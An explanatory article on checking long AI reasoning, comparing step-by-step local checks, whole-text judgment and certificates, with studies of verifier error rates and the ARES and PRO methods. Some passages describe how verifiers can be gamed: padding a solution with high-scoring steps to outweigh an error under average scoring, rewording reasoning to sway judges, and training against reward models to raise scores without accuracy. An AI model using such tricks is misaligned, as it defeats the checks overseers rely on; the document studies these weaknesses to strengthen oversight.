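# Locally Checkable Certificates and Holistic Judgment in the Oversight of Long AI Reasoning

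## What does it mean to check reasoning locally or as a whole?

An AI system working on a hard problem usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and there can be far more of it than anyone has time to redo. Relying on the answer therefore requires a person, a model or a program to check the reasoning and decide whether to accept it. Holistic judgment means reading the whole text and forming one verdict on it. Local checking means examining whether the material cited in a single step justifies that step, without trusting the rest of the text. Some systems also supply a certificate, extra material that lets a simple checker confirm an answer without trusting whoever produced it.

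The problem of length has grown quickly in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code. At one line a second, reading it without a break would take more than six months. The communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this because programs checked the proof against fixed rules. Most AI reasoning is ordinary prose, for which no such program exists.

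### Steps, premises and verifiers

A *trajectory* is the full text of a system's reasoning from the task to the final answer, including any actions the system takes and any observations it gets back. A *step* is one unit of a trajectory that asserts something new. The size of the unit is a choice. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows anything from a single sentence to an entire theorem. It also separates base claims, which come with the problem, from derived claims, which the system adds.

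The *premises* of a step are the earlier claims it depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines them as a set of claims that is enough to verify the step, but would not be if any one were removed. In a long trajectory this set is usually small, and the claims in it may be many pages back.

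The *generator* is the untrusted system that writes the trajectory, and the *verifier* is whatever decides whether to accept it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier as a function that takes a question and a chain of reasoning and returns a score between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose a threshold for acceptance.

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a flawed trajectory and a *false rejection* when it rejects a sound one. Either error is trivial to avoid on its own. For example, a verifier that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. A low rate of one error therefore means little unless the rate of the other is also known.

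### A tank with a leak

Suppose an empty 240-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4 litres a minute, and the task is to find out how long it takes to fill. A generator writes:

1. The tank holds 240 litres, gains 12 litres a minute and loses 4.
2. The net rate is 16 litres a minute.
3. Filling the tank takes 240 / 16 = 15 minutes.
4. This is confirmed, because 15 × 16 = 240.

The generator added the leak when it should have subtracted it. The net rate is 12 − 4 = 8 litres a minute, so the tank takes 30 minutes to fill. Sign errors also occur in research. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three of them, none with Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error.

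Only step 2 introduces an error. Step 3 is correct given step 2, since the tank would fill in 15 minutes if the net rate were 16. The multiplication in step 4 is also correct, but it reuses the wrong rate, and 240/*r* multiplied by *r* is 240 for any rate *r*. A net rate of 5 in step 2 would have led to 48 minutes in step 3 and also passed the check in step 4. Step 4 can only catch a mistake in the division. A useful check would go back to the facts in step 1. In 15 minutes, 180 litres flow in and 60 leak out, which leaves the tank half full.

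Steps 3 and 4 are *propagated errors*, which follow correctly from an earlier wrong step. Mukherjee and colleagues call such a step an "accumulation error" and a mistake like the one in step 2 a "native error". Researchers disagree on how to grade propagated errors. Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of a logical step undefined if it follows an incorrect one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels *prefixes* instead of single steps, where a prefix is the trajectory up to a given point. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so every longer prefix is wrong as well. For the tank, the first prefix is right and the other three are wrong, and the verifier has to find where the change happens.

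*Error masking* occurs when later text makes an earlier error less likely to be noticed. Unlike error propagation, which depends only on the steps, masking depends on the reader. If a verifier would spot the wrong sign after reading steps 1 and 2 but is more likely to miss it after reading all four, then steps 3 and 4 have masked the error. Only experiments on actual verifiers can show whether this happens, but text like step 4 is common. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they mostly confirm it.

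Later text can also correct an error. Suppose the generator had noticed the half-full tank, withdrawn step 2, and worked out a net rate of 8 and a time of 30 minutes. This would be *honest correction*, because the text draws attention to the error and the final answer no longer depends on it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a step wrong if it builds on a mistake, and right if it repairs the mistake or starts afresh without error. The two kinds of step can look alike, and *FoE* (2026) has a separate category, "fake correction", for cases that do not amount to true correction.

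### How much the verifier sees, and how it decides

A verifier may see a single step or the entire trajectory, and it may reach its verdict by learned judgment or by applying a fixed rule. Either method can be used with either view, so checking step by step is not necessarily more rigorous than reading the whole text.

| What the verifier judges | Learned judgment | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | A model judging a whole proof | A program that reruns an entire calculation |
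| One step at a time | A process reward model; a person checking one cited lemma | A proof assistant such as Lean |

In the simplest case, a model receives all four steps of the tank solution and returns one verdict on the whole proof.

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a trajectory, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. In the standard design, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the model takes the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions or to reward a model during training.

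Its place in the grid needs a qualification, because a process reward model of this design judges one step but takes all the earlier text as input. When it scores step 3 of the tank solution, its input includes the wrong step 2, which may affect the score. Later steps are not in the input, so step 4 cannot affect the score of step 2. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, accordingly treat the size of the unit being judged and the amount of earlier text supplied with it as separate design choices. A *local check* in the strict sense uses only the step, its stated premises and its stated justification, and many process reward models do not meet that standard. They also make false rejections. One that Yang and colleagues tested recognised 79 percent of flawless solutions as correct, but only 27 percent of solutions that contained a mistake and then repaired it.

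A person checking one cited lemma comes closer to the strict sense. A lemma is a proved result used in a longer argument. The person confirms that the lemma exists, that its conditions hold at this point in the argument, and that the step claims nothing stronger than the lemma proves. They do not check the lemma's own proof. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, place the same demands on citations in a system where AI models do the checking. Mathematicians have long had to work this way because none of them can personally verify everything they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The check is local but still takes judgment, because deciding whether a lemma's conditions hold may require an expert, and experts can be wrong.

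A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every inference. In the proof assistant Lean, a person or an AI system may search for a proof by any method, but the result has to pass the *kernel*, a small program that implements the rules of Lean's logic. *What is the kernel?* explains that this lets users ignore possible bugs in the search and rely on the kernel alone.

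A checker that follows a fixed rule can still accept a false proof. In July 2026, a bug let a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, pass Lean's kernel, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Even without bugs, Lean can establish only that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement someone meant to prove, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. If the formal version of the tank problem defined the net rate as 12 + 4, the kernel would accept 15 minutes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore relied on experts' vetting of the statement, used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several checkers.

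Proof assistants are reliable, but their reach is limited because someone must first translate the problem into a formal language. Saldivar and Slivinski try to keep the local checks without the formal language. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of small changes, each with a stated justification, and asks an AI judge whether the justification accounts for the whole change. This is a narrower question than whether the conclusion follows. In step 2 of the tank solution, the judge would have to decide whether a gain of 12 and a loss of 4 justify a net rate of 16, which they do not.

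### Why checking single steps can be enough

A verifier can vouch for a long argument without ever considering it as a whole. If the starting facts hold, and every step follows from facts or steps already accepted, then the conclusion holds by induction.

To see why, suppose some step were false, and take the first false one. Its premises all come earlier, so they are true. But the step follows from them, so it must also be true, which is a contradiction. Every step is therefore true, including the last one, which is the conclusion.

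You et al. call a chain "hard-sound" when every derived claim follows with certainty from the claims before it. Fang et al. apply the same idea to a single step, which counts as true only if all its premises have already passed and the inference from them passes too. They also require that the links between premises and steps never form a circle. Otherwise, two false steps could justify each other, and both would pass.

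The proof does not depend on the length of the argument. A longer trajectory requires more checks, but each check can stay as small as before, and the verifier never needs to consider the whole text at once. A strictly local check of step 2 does not include steps 3 and 4, so later text cannot affect it.

By the same induction, at least one step in the tank solution must fail to follow from its premises, because the facts in step 1 are true and the answer of 15 minutes is false. Step 2 is the one that fails. The other three pass, so a verifier that sampled only steps 3 and 4 would find nothing wrong. The guarantee holds only if the verifier checks every step on which the conclusion depends. After an honest correction, the new answer of 30 minutes depends on step 1 and the corrected rate, so a verifier that tracks premises can reject step 2 and still accept the answer.

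The guarantee also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the premises are true. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is valid, but the Texas figure is wrong, and so is the answer. The second assumption is that every step that passes the check follows from its premises. A sound kernel ensures this, but a learned judge will sometimes pass a step that does not follow, so the conclusion is only probable.

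The induction also does not show that an answer is wrong when a step fails. If the generator had carelessly doubled its 15 minutes at the end, it would have reached the right answer, 30, through two mistakes. A local checker would still reject that trajectory, but this would not count as a false rejection because the reasoning is flawed.

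## Can later text hide an earlier error from a verifier that reads everything?

Unlike a strictly local check, a verifier that reads the whole trajectory also reads the text that follows an error. That text might make the verifier less likely to notice the wrong sign in the tank solution. Even if the verifier notices the error, some common ways of combining step scores let later text outweigh it. Experiments show that model verifiers miss many errors and are easy to sway, but not yet that later text is the cause. Sometimes later text helps a verifier find a mistake.

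### Three ways to hide an error

A later check may reuse the wrong value, as step 4 of the tank solution does. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a model that needed the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. The remainder is 1, because 31 × 33 = 1023, but the model wrote 29. It got three more remainders wrong and used them all in later multiplications. Its final answer agreed with its working, so a check for contradictions between the two found none.

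Any check that only compares a solution with itself has this weakness. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1 percent of the failed solutions contained only true equations. In one of them, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, and then calculated correctly to the end. An automatic detector flagged 12 percent of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18.3 percent of correct solutions. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge a similar limit in their step-by-step system, which can miss a misreading such as "at least" for "at most".

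Later steps may also be valid given the error, as step 3 is, and in a long trajectory dozens of such steps can follow a single wrong one. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a proof in which everything after one false premise follows correctly. A reader who judges such a text by general impression will find mostly sound reasoning. Spot checks do little better, since checking five of 40 steps at random finds a single wrong step one time in eight. You et al. designed their step checker, ARES, to handle propagated errors.

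Finally, a verifier may pay less attention to each step of a longer text. This is plausible for people and for models, but the evidence is weak. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave four models whole solutions to competition problems and a list of error types, and asked them to pick out the flawed solutions. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions the model catches with the share of the solutions it flags that are actually flawed. Three models scored lower on solutions of more than nine steps than on solutions of more than seven. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 83 to 67 percent. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, rose from 80 to 86 percent. About three-quarters of the solutions had seven steps or fewer and none had more than 13, so these scores rest on few cases and are weak evidence about trajectories hundreds of steps long.

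### How often verifiers accept flawed work

Model verifiers often accept incorrect responses, though the rate varies widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use to reward models during training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted none of the incorrect responses and rejected 10.4 percent of the correct ones. Some learned verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct responses. On a different test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2 percent of correct responses and accepted only 2.0 percent of incorrect ones.

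Suppose a generator gets 800 of 1,000 problems right. Based on the MATH-500 figures, the model verifier would accept about 670 correct responses and 67 incorrect ones, so one accepted response in 11 would be wrong, compared with one in five without a verifier. But error rates measured on one generator may not hold for another. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answer and rejected 68 percent of incorrect responses from weaker generators but only 17 percent from stronger ones.

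Most of these studies measure only whether the final answer is right, so they do not show which step a verifier overlooked. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by planting the errors themselves. The human-made part of their benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each solution, the researchers took a correct proof, picked a target grade between 0 and 7, and inserted subtle errors that would lower the score to that grade under the marking scheme. Typical errors were imprecise notation and lemmas applied without justification. Two experts graded the results independently.

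The researchers measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade much more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts reached 0.76. None of the 20 models reached 0.70 agreement with the human grades, a level that earlier work on automated scoring treats as acceptable, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. With only the problem and the solution, the best model reached 0.53. This condition is closer to the oversight of new reasoning, where nobody has a reference solution.

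Models also tended to grade too generously. Ospanov and colleagues examined four of them more closely, and three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, even with the marking scheme, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. A model that gave a wrong grade may still have found the planted error but deducted the wrong number of points. The results also come from only six problems.

Errors that models make on their own are hard to catch too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions. Physicists and AI models labelled the first false step in each flawed solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight model verifiers then read the solutions without a reference answer. On average,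 they missed 38 percent of the flawed solutions and named the exact first false step in 26 percent. The best verifier, Fable 5, flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones.

Missing steps are another weak point. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges passed between 78 and 99 percent of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. The judges had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes infer a missing step from later text, so passing such a solution may be reasonable. The high pass rate shows that judges usually do not flag gaps, but it does not show that they accept false steps.

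Wording and training pressure can also mislead a verifier. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewording an agent's reasoning can change a judge's verdict even when the agent's actions stay the same. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model against process reward models can raise its scores while its accuracy stays low.

### Correct answers after flawed reasoning

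A correct final answer can make the flawed reasoning before it look sound. Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students examine solutions by two 2025-era models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 problems. The models answered 80.1 percent correctly, but only 39.7 percent of the solutions had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the models' 13 correct answers came from sound reasoning. Across all the flawed solutions, the most common faults were logical fallacies and guesses based on examples or patterns.

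Yeadon and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Of 154 physics solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of these. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In the remaining 14, the error concerned a side claim or did not affect the result. Newer models may explain part of the difference, and the labelling rules also explain part of it. Guo and colleagues counted guesses and unjustified conclusions as flaws, whereas Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked support.

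Verifiers are also harder to score when a solution reaches a correct answer through unsound reasoning, because a verifier that correctly flags the reasoning can appear to have rejected a sound solution. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examined steps that step-level evaluators had flagged in solutions with correct conclusions, and found that 44.4 percent of the flagged steps contained errors.

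Yeadon and colleagues then tested directly whether belief in the conclusion affects judgments about earlier steps. They left each solution unchanged and gave seven of the verifiers an answer labelled as known to be correct. In 177 cases, a verifier had already located the first error exactly without a reference answer. The verifiers passed two of these flawed solutions when given the true answer, and 98 (55 percent) when given the solution's own wrong answer.

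The false label also misled stronger verifiers. The share of flawed solutions that Fable 5 flagged fell from 83 to 19 percent under that label. When verifiers saw a wrong answer presented as correct, they also flagged many sound solutions that they had passed before. In 83 percent of these new flags, they blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

This is the strongest evidence that something outside a step can keep a verifier from detecting an error in that step. But the false assurance came from the experimenters' instructions, which the verifiers had reason to trust. The experiment did not test assurances from the generator itself, such as "this is confirmed", which carry less authority.

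### When scoring rules let later text outweigh an error

A verifier that scores each step has to combine the scores into one verdict, and the rule for combining them determines whether later text can make up for a bad step. Tiwari and colleagues use two rules for the process reward models they test. Skywork's model estimates the chance of eventual success, so they use the last step's score. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so they use the lowest score.

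Suppose a verifier scores each step from the problem and the text up to that point, and gives the four steps of the tank solution 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.95. It has noticed that something is wrong with step 2. The combined score then develops as follows:

| Rule | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
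| Product | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.65, all four rules reject the solution after step 2. After step 4, the last-step and average rules accept it, although the answer still depends on the wrong rate.

This holds in general. Each score depends only on the text up to its own step, so appending a step doesn't change the earlier scores. Let the new step have score *r*, between 0 and 1.

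- **Last step:** the new total is *r*, whatever came before.
- **Average:** if the average of the first *n* steps is *m*, the new average is *m* + (*r* − *m*)/(*n* + 1), which is higher whenever *r* is greater than *m*.
- **Minimum:** the new total is the smaller of the old minimum and *r*, so it cannot rise.
- **Product:** the new total is the old product times *r*, and *r* is at most 1, so it cannot rise.

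Under the average rule, a generator can make an error's effect on the score arbitrarily small by adding high-scoring steps. Another 18 steps at 0.95 would raise the tank solution's average above 0.9.

Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores prevents later text from hiding an earlier error, but only if the verifier scores each step without seeing the text after it. Guo and colleagues' own step checker accepts a solution only if every step passes, but it also receives the later steps as context. Its instructions are to judge each step by what came before. If the later text influences it anyway, the verdict on step 2 can change and the guarantee is lost. Neither rule helps if the verifier gives the wrong step a high score in the first place.

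Strict rules have a drawback too, because they are more likely to reject a sound solution the longer it is. If a sound solution has 100 steps and each scores 0.99, the product of the scores is only 0.37. If a verifier wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects a solution for any flag, it will reject 63 percent of sound 100-step solutions. Yeadon and colleagues saw this problem when verifiers judged one step at a time and any flag counted as a rejection. The weakest verifier rejected about 82 percent of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 rejected about 3 percent.

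Taking the *n*th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length but brings back the original problem. For the tank solution, the geometric mean rises from 0.42 after step 2 to 0.59 after step 4.

### Honest correction

A rule that rejects any solution containing an error will also reject solutions that correct their own errors. Suppose the same four scores belonged to a different solution, in which step 3 withdraws the wrong rate and step 4 correctly works out 30 minutes. The minimum would still be 0.2, so the verifier would reject a correct answer. The last-step rule would rightly accept it.

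Such corrections are common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 trajectories by five models on mathematics, science and debate questions into graphs, linking each step to the later steps that use, question or contradict it. The paper distinguishes local checks, in which a model questions a recent step and revisits it within the next few steps, from global checks, which start after the model has reached a first answer. The reasoning models averaged 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global checks per trajectory.

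The local checks were also useful. When a model explicitly corrected itself, 84 percent of the new steps were correct, compared with 64 percent of the steps they replaced. Models therefore often "corrected" steps that were already right, but the new steps contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20 percent of cases compared with 5 percent. Global checks, by contrast, mostly confirm the first answer. An AI model judged whether the steps were correct, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

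Lee and colleagues also found that 79.6 percent of the reasoning models' wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0 percent contributed to a correct answer, and only 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. A verifier that rejected every trajectory containing a wrong step would therefore reject many good answers.

One response is to have the verifier excuse errors that are later corrected. *OPV* (2025) instructs a verifier to count a step as correct if a later revision is "both accurate and reasonable". It also allows the verifier to accept a whole solution if the conclusion is right and at least one approach is sound. This avoids penalizing honest corrections, but it makes the verdict on an early step depend on later text again, so a generator that only appears to fix its mistake could also benefit.

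A better rule would take the minimum over only the steps that the answer depends on. In the corrected tank solution, the answer depends on steps 1, 3 and 4, and their minimum score is 0.7. In the original, it also depends on step 2, and the minimum is 0.2. The scores are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish them. The verifier also has to identify which steps support which, and if it gets this wrong, it can miss an error.

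### Is later text the cause?

Most of the evidence so far shows that verifiers overlook errors or give in to outside assurances. To establish masking, a study has to show that a verifier would have caught the same error if the later text had been different.

Yeadon and colleagues' step-by-step test comes closest to such a study. Verifiers could not see anything after the current step, so they should have missed fewer errors if later text strongly masked them. Instead, they passed slightly more of the flawed solutions (42 percent, up from 38) and named the exact first error in fewer of them (20 percent, down from 26). This counts against a large masking effect in these solutions, especially since a single flag on any step was enough to reject a solution.

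The test does not rule out masking, because it changed several things at once. The verifiers judged each step separately, were told to assume that earlier steps had been checked, and never saw a final answer. These other changes could have cancelled out a benefit from hiding the later text. The solutions were also short, with a median of 10 to 13 steps among the flawed ones, and nobody had written them to deceive a verifier.

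Later text can also expose an error, which may be why hiding that text from the verifier did not help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a wrong step often looks plausible until its consequences appear. In the tank solution, a verifier might accept a net rate of 16 litres a minute but question it if a later step mentioned that 60 litres had leaked out. Their method checks whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step supports the next one.

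Wang and colleagues prove that a detector that relies only on the first question cannot always find the earliest point at which a problem becomes visible, because two trajectories can have the same answers to the first question throughout and differ on the second. Their point applies to fallible verifiers, which sometimes accept a step because it looks plausible. It is consistent with the induction behind local checking, since a perfect checker would reject the first invalid step at once, without needing later text.

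An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the text up to and including the error fixed and varying only what follows. For the tank solution, the versions might be:

| Text after the wrong step 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the baseline detection rate |
| A correct but irrelevant conversion of 240 litres to cubic metres | Tests the effect of length |
| Step 3, which divides by the wrong rate | Tests the effect of valid steps built on the error |
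| Steps 3 and 4, including the circular check | Tests the effect of a self-check that reuses the wrong value |
| A calculation showing that the tank is half full after 15 minutes | Tests whether later text exposes the error |

For each version, the researchers would ask the verifier whether step 2 is correct. A verdict on the whole solution would not be enough, because the verifier might reject it for a different reason. The masking effect of a continuation is the detection rate for the error in step 2 when nothing follows it, minus the rate when that continuation follows. A negative value would mean that the later text helped the verifier detect the error. The continuations should all be the same length, so that differences in their effects are not due to length.

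The experiment would also need solutions in which step 2 is correct, followed by the same kinds of text. Otherwise, text that made verifiers more lenient about everything would look as if it specifically hid errors. The experiment would need many problems and several verifiers too, because a single sign error in one water-tank problem is weak evidence.

No published study seems to vary the continuation in this way. Yeadon and colleagues' collection would be a natural starting point because it contains 107 flawed solutions with the first false step already labelled.

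## How does step-by-step checking work, and what should the checker see?

A checker that never sees later text still has to decide how far to trust earlier text. If it takes the wrong net rate in the tank solution as given, it will pass both steps that follow from it. If it ignores earlier steps and works only from the problem, it has to redo more of the derivation at every step. ARES, the step checker that You and colleagues designed, falls between these two approaches by testing each claim only against claims that have already passed. When the support for a claim is uncertain, ARES keeps the claim as a premise in some runs and drops it in others.

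### How ARES works

ARES needs a solution that someone has already split into claims. It also needs an *entailment model*, which takes a set of premises and one claim and returns the probability that the premises support the claim. You and colleagues used language models for this. The model picked one of seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the researchers converted the labels to numbers between 1 and 0. One run of ARES goes like this:

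1. Start with the base claims, which come with the problem. Keep each one with a probability fixed in advance, usually at or close to 1.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the current premises support the next derived claim, and record the answer.
3. Add that claim to the premises with a probability equal to the answer. A claim with support of 0.8 therefore stays in about eight runs out of ten.
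4. Go on to the next claim, until none are left.

After *N* runs, a claim's score is the average of its recorded support. ARES flags the claim if the score is below a threshold, which the researchers chose using labelled examples. For claim *k*, the average is an estimate of

τ(*k*) = Σ Pr(*S*) × E(*S*, *k*)

The sum covers every set *S* of earlier claims that a run could have kept. Pr(*S*) is the probability that a run keeps exactly that set, and E(*S*, *k*) is the support the entailment model gives claim *k* with *S* as the premises. With 50 earlier claims there are more than a quadrillion such sets, so ARES samples them instead of computing the sum.

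In the tank example, step 1 only restates the problem, so every run keeps it. Suppose the entailment model gives step 2 support of 0.2, and gives steps 3 and 4 support of 0.95 when the wrong rate is among the premises and 0.05 when it is not. About eight runs in ten then drop the wrong rate, so step 3 scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23.

| Claim | ARES score | Score if the checker trusts all earlier steps |
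|---|---|---|
| Step 2: the net rate is 16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Step 3: filling takes 15 minutes | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Step 4: this is confirmed | 0.23 | 0.95 |

ARES also handles solutions that correct their own mistakes. In the corrected tank solution, steps 3 and 4 do not need step 2, so both keep their support in the runs that drop it, and the final claim would score about 0.9. That score reflects the steps the answer depends on, without anyone having to map them first. This assumes that the entailment model ignores the wrong rate in the two runs out of ten that still contain it.

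ARES does not protect against an entailment model that misjudges the original error. If the model gave step 2 a support score of 0.95, step 3 would also score high, at about 0.9.

### How many runs are enough

You and colleagues prove that if a solution has *m* derived claims and

*N* ≥ log(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every claim's average is within ε of its true τ. The proof is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that one claim's average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). The chance that this happens to any of the *m* claims is at most *m* times as large. Setting that figure equal to δ and solving for *N* gives the bound.

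For 50 claims, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 381 runs. Each run queries the entailment model once per claim, so the total is about 19,000 queries. A solution ten times as long needs only 496 runs, because *m* appears inside the logarithm, but each run is also ten times as long. The number of runs grows faster with precision than with length, and halving ε quadruples it.

In practice ARES needs far fewer queries, because many runs check the same claim against the same premises and the program can reuse the answer. In tests, ARES made between 3 and 31 percent of the theoretical number of queries (You et al.), which would reduce the 19,000 queries to about 600 to 6,000. If the entailment model always answered 0 or 1 and every run kept all the base claims, one run would be enough. Accuracy also held up fairly well with looser settings, which require fewer runs. For ten claims, going from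 265 runs to 17 lowered the score on one benchmark from 64.0 to 59.5 percent and left the scores on two others almost unchanged.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. It means that the estimate is close to τ, but τ is defined by the entailment model's own answers. A model that confidently accepts wrong steps will therefore produce high scores with very tight error bounds.

### Where ARES helps

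You et al. compared ARES with several other methods on four benchmarks, using macro-F1. This metric averages the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for flawed steps, so a method cannot score well by passing every step. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES averaged 72.1 percent, 8.2 points above the best alternative. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it averaged about 59 percent.

Most of the lead came from ClaimTrees, a synthetic benchmark of long chains. A typical step reads "I have AZ, I use rule (AZ -> DG) to derive DG". The problem leaves out one rule that the chain uses, so the step using that rule is unsound, as is every step after it. ARES scored 90.3 percent, 27.6 points ahead of the next method. On chains of 50 steps it reached about 89 percent, while a checker that treated all earlier steps as correct fell to 34 percent.

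ARES loses most of its advantage on more natural solutions. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions with altered steps, a plain judge that read the whole chain scored 64.3 percent to ARES's 64.0, and with Qwen3-4B the judge led 67.5 to 63.6. On DeltaBench, which has long chains written by models, ARES easily beat the whole-chain judge but was only a point better than the checker that trusted earlier steps. You et al. explain that natural solutions contain fewer propagated errors and that annotators do not always label them. When they planted errors that no later step used, the whole-chain judge did about as well as ARES.

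So ARES is mainly better at judging the steps after the first error. If one flagged step is enough to reject a solution, this advantage may not matter. In one ClaimTrees example, the checker that trusts earlier steps scores the first wrong step 0 and the next step, which follows from it, 1. It would still reject the solution because of the 0.

The difference does matter when the verdict rests on the last step. You et al. had each method choose between a correct solution and an altered one. When the choice was based on the final step's score, ARES was right 66 percent of the time, the checker that assumes earlier steps are correct 24 percent, and the whole-chain judge 25 percent. Guessing would be right half the time, so the two low figures probably come from ties, where both final steps got the same score. When the choice was based on the average score over all steps, the checker that assumes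 earlier steps are correct did slightly better than ARES, 79 percent to 73.

### When an error shows only later

ARES is designed so that later text cannot affect the verdict on an earlier step, even when that text would expose an error. PRO, Wang and colleagues' system, does use such evidence. Its *incoming check* tests whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support a step, and its *outgoing check* tests whether the step is a valid premise for the next one.

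PRO flags any step that fails the incoming check. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the mistake could be in either of the two neighbouring steps, so PRO splits both into smaller pieces and checks again. Once PRO confirms a problem, a language model lists up to five steps where it may have originated. PRO rewrites each one, and the model chooses among them, partly by whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

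Wang and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 of the solution gives a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4, on genetic risk and immune cells, are reasonable. Only step 5 contains an obvious mistake, "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug). A checker that only worked forwards identified step 5 as the error, while PRO traced the error back to step 2.

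The outgoing check would not catch the tank error, though. A net rate of 16 supports the calculation 240 / 16 = 15, so step 2 would pass. The check would help if step 3 had given the tank's gain as 8 litres a minute, because that conflicts with step 2. It finds an error only when the next step contradicts it, so it misses errors that the next step carries forward.

The researchers tested PRO with four language models on 400 school mathematics solutions and 450 medical ones, half of which had an error inserted. The table gives averages over the four models and compares PRO with Graph of Verification, a method by Fang, Zhang and colleagues that only checks forwards.

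| Task | Method | Flawed solutions with the first error located | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Forwards only | 72% | 95% |
| Mathematics | PRO | 74% | 93% |
| Medicine | Forwards only | 26% | 77% |
| Medicine | PRO | 37% | 70% |

In mathematics, PRO's gain is small. In medicine, it locates many more errors, though still fewer than half, and it also rejects more sound solutions. On a third task, adding up triangles of numbers, PRO scored slightly lower on the smallest problems (98.4 percent against 99.4) and much higher on the largest (56.5 against 46.6). This fits the idea that later evidence is more useful when an error can carry through more steps.

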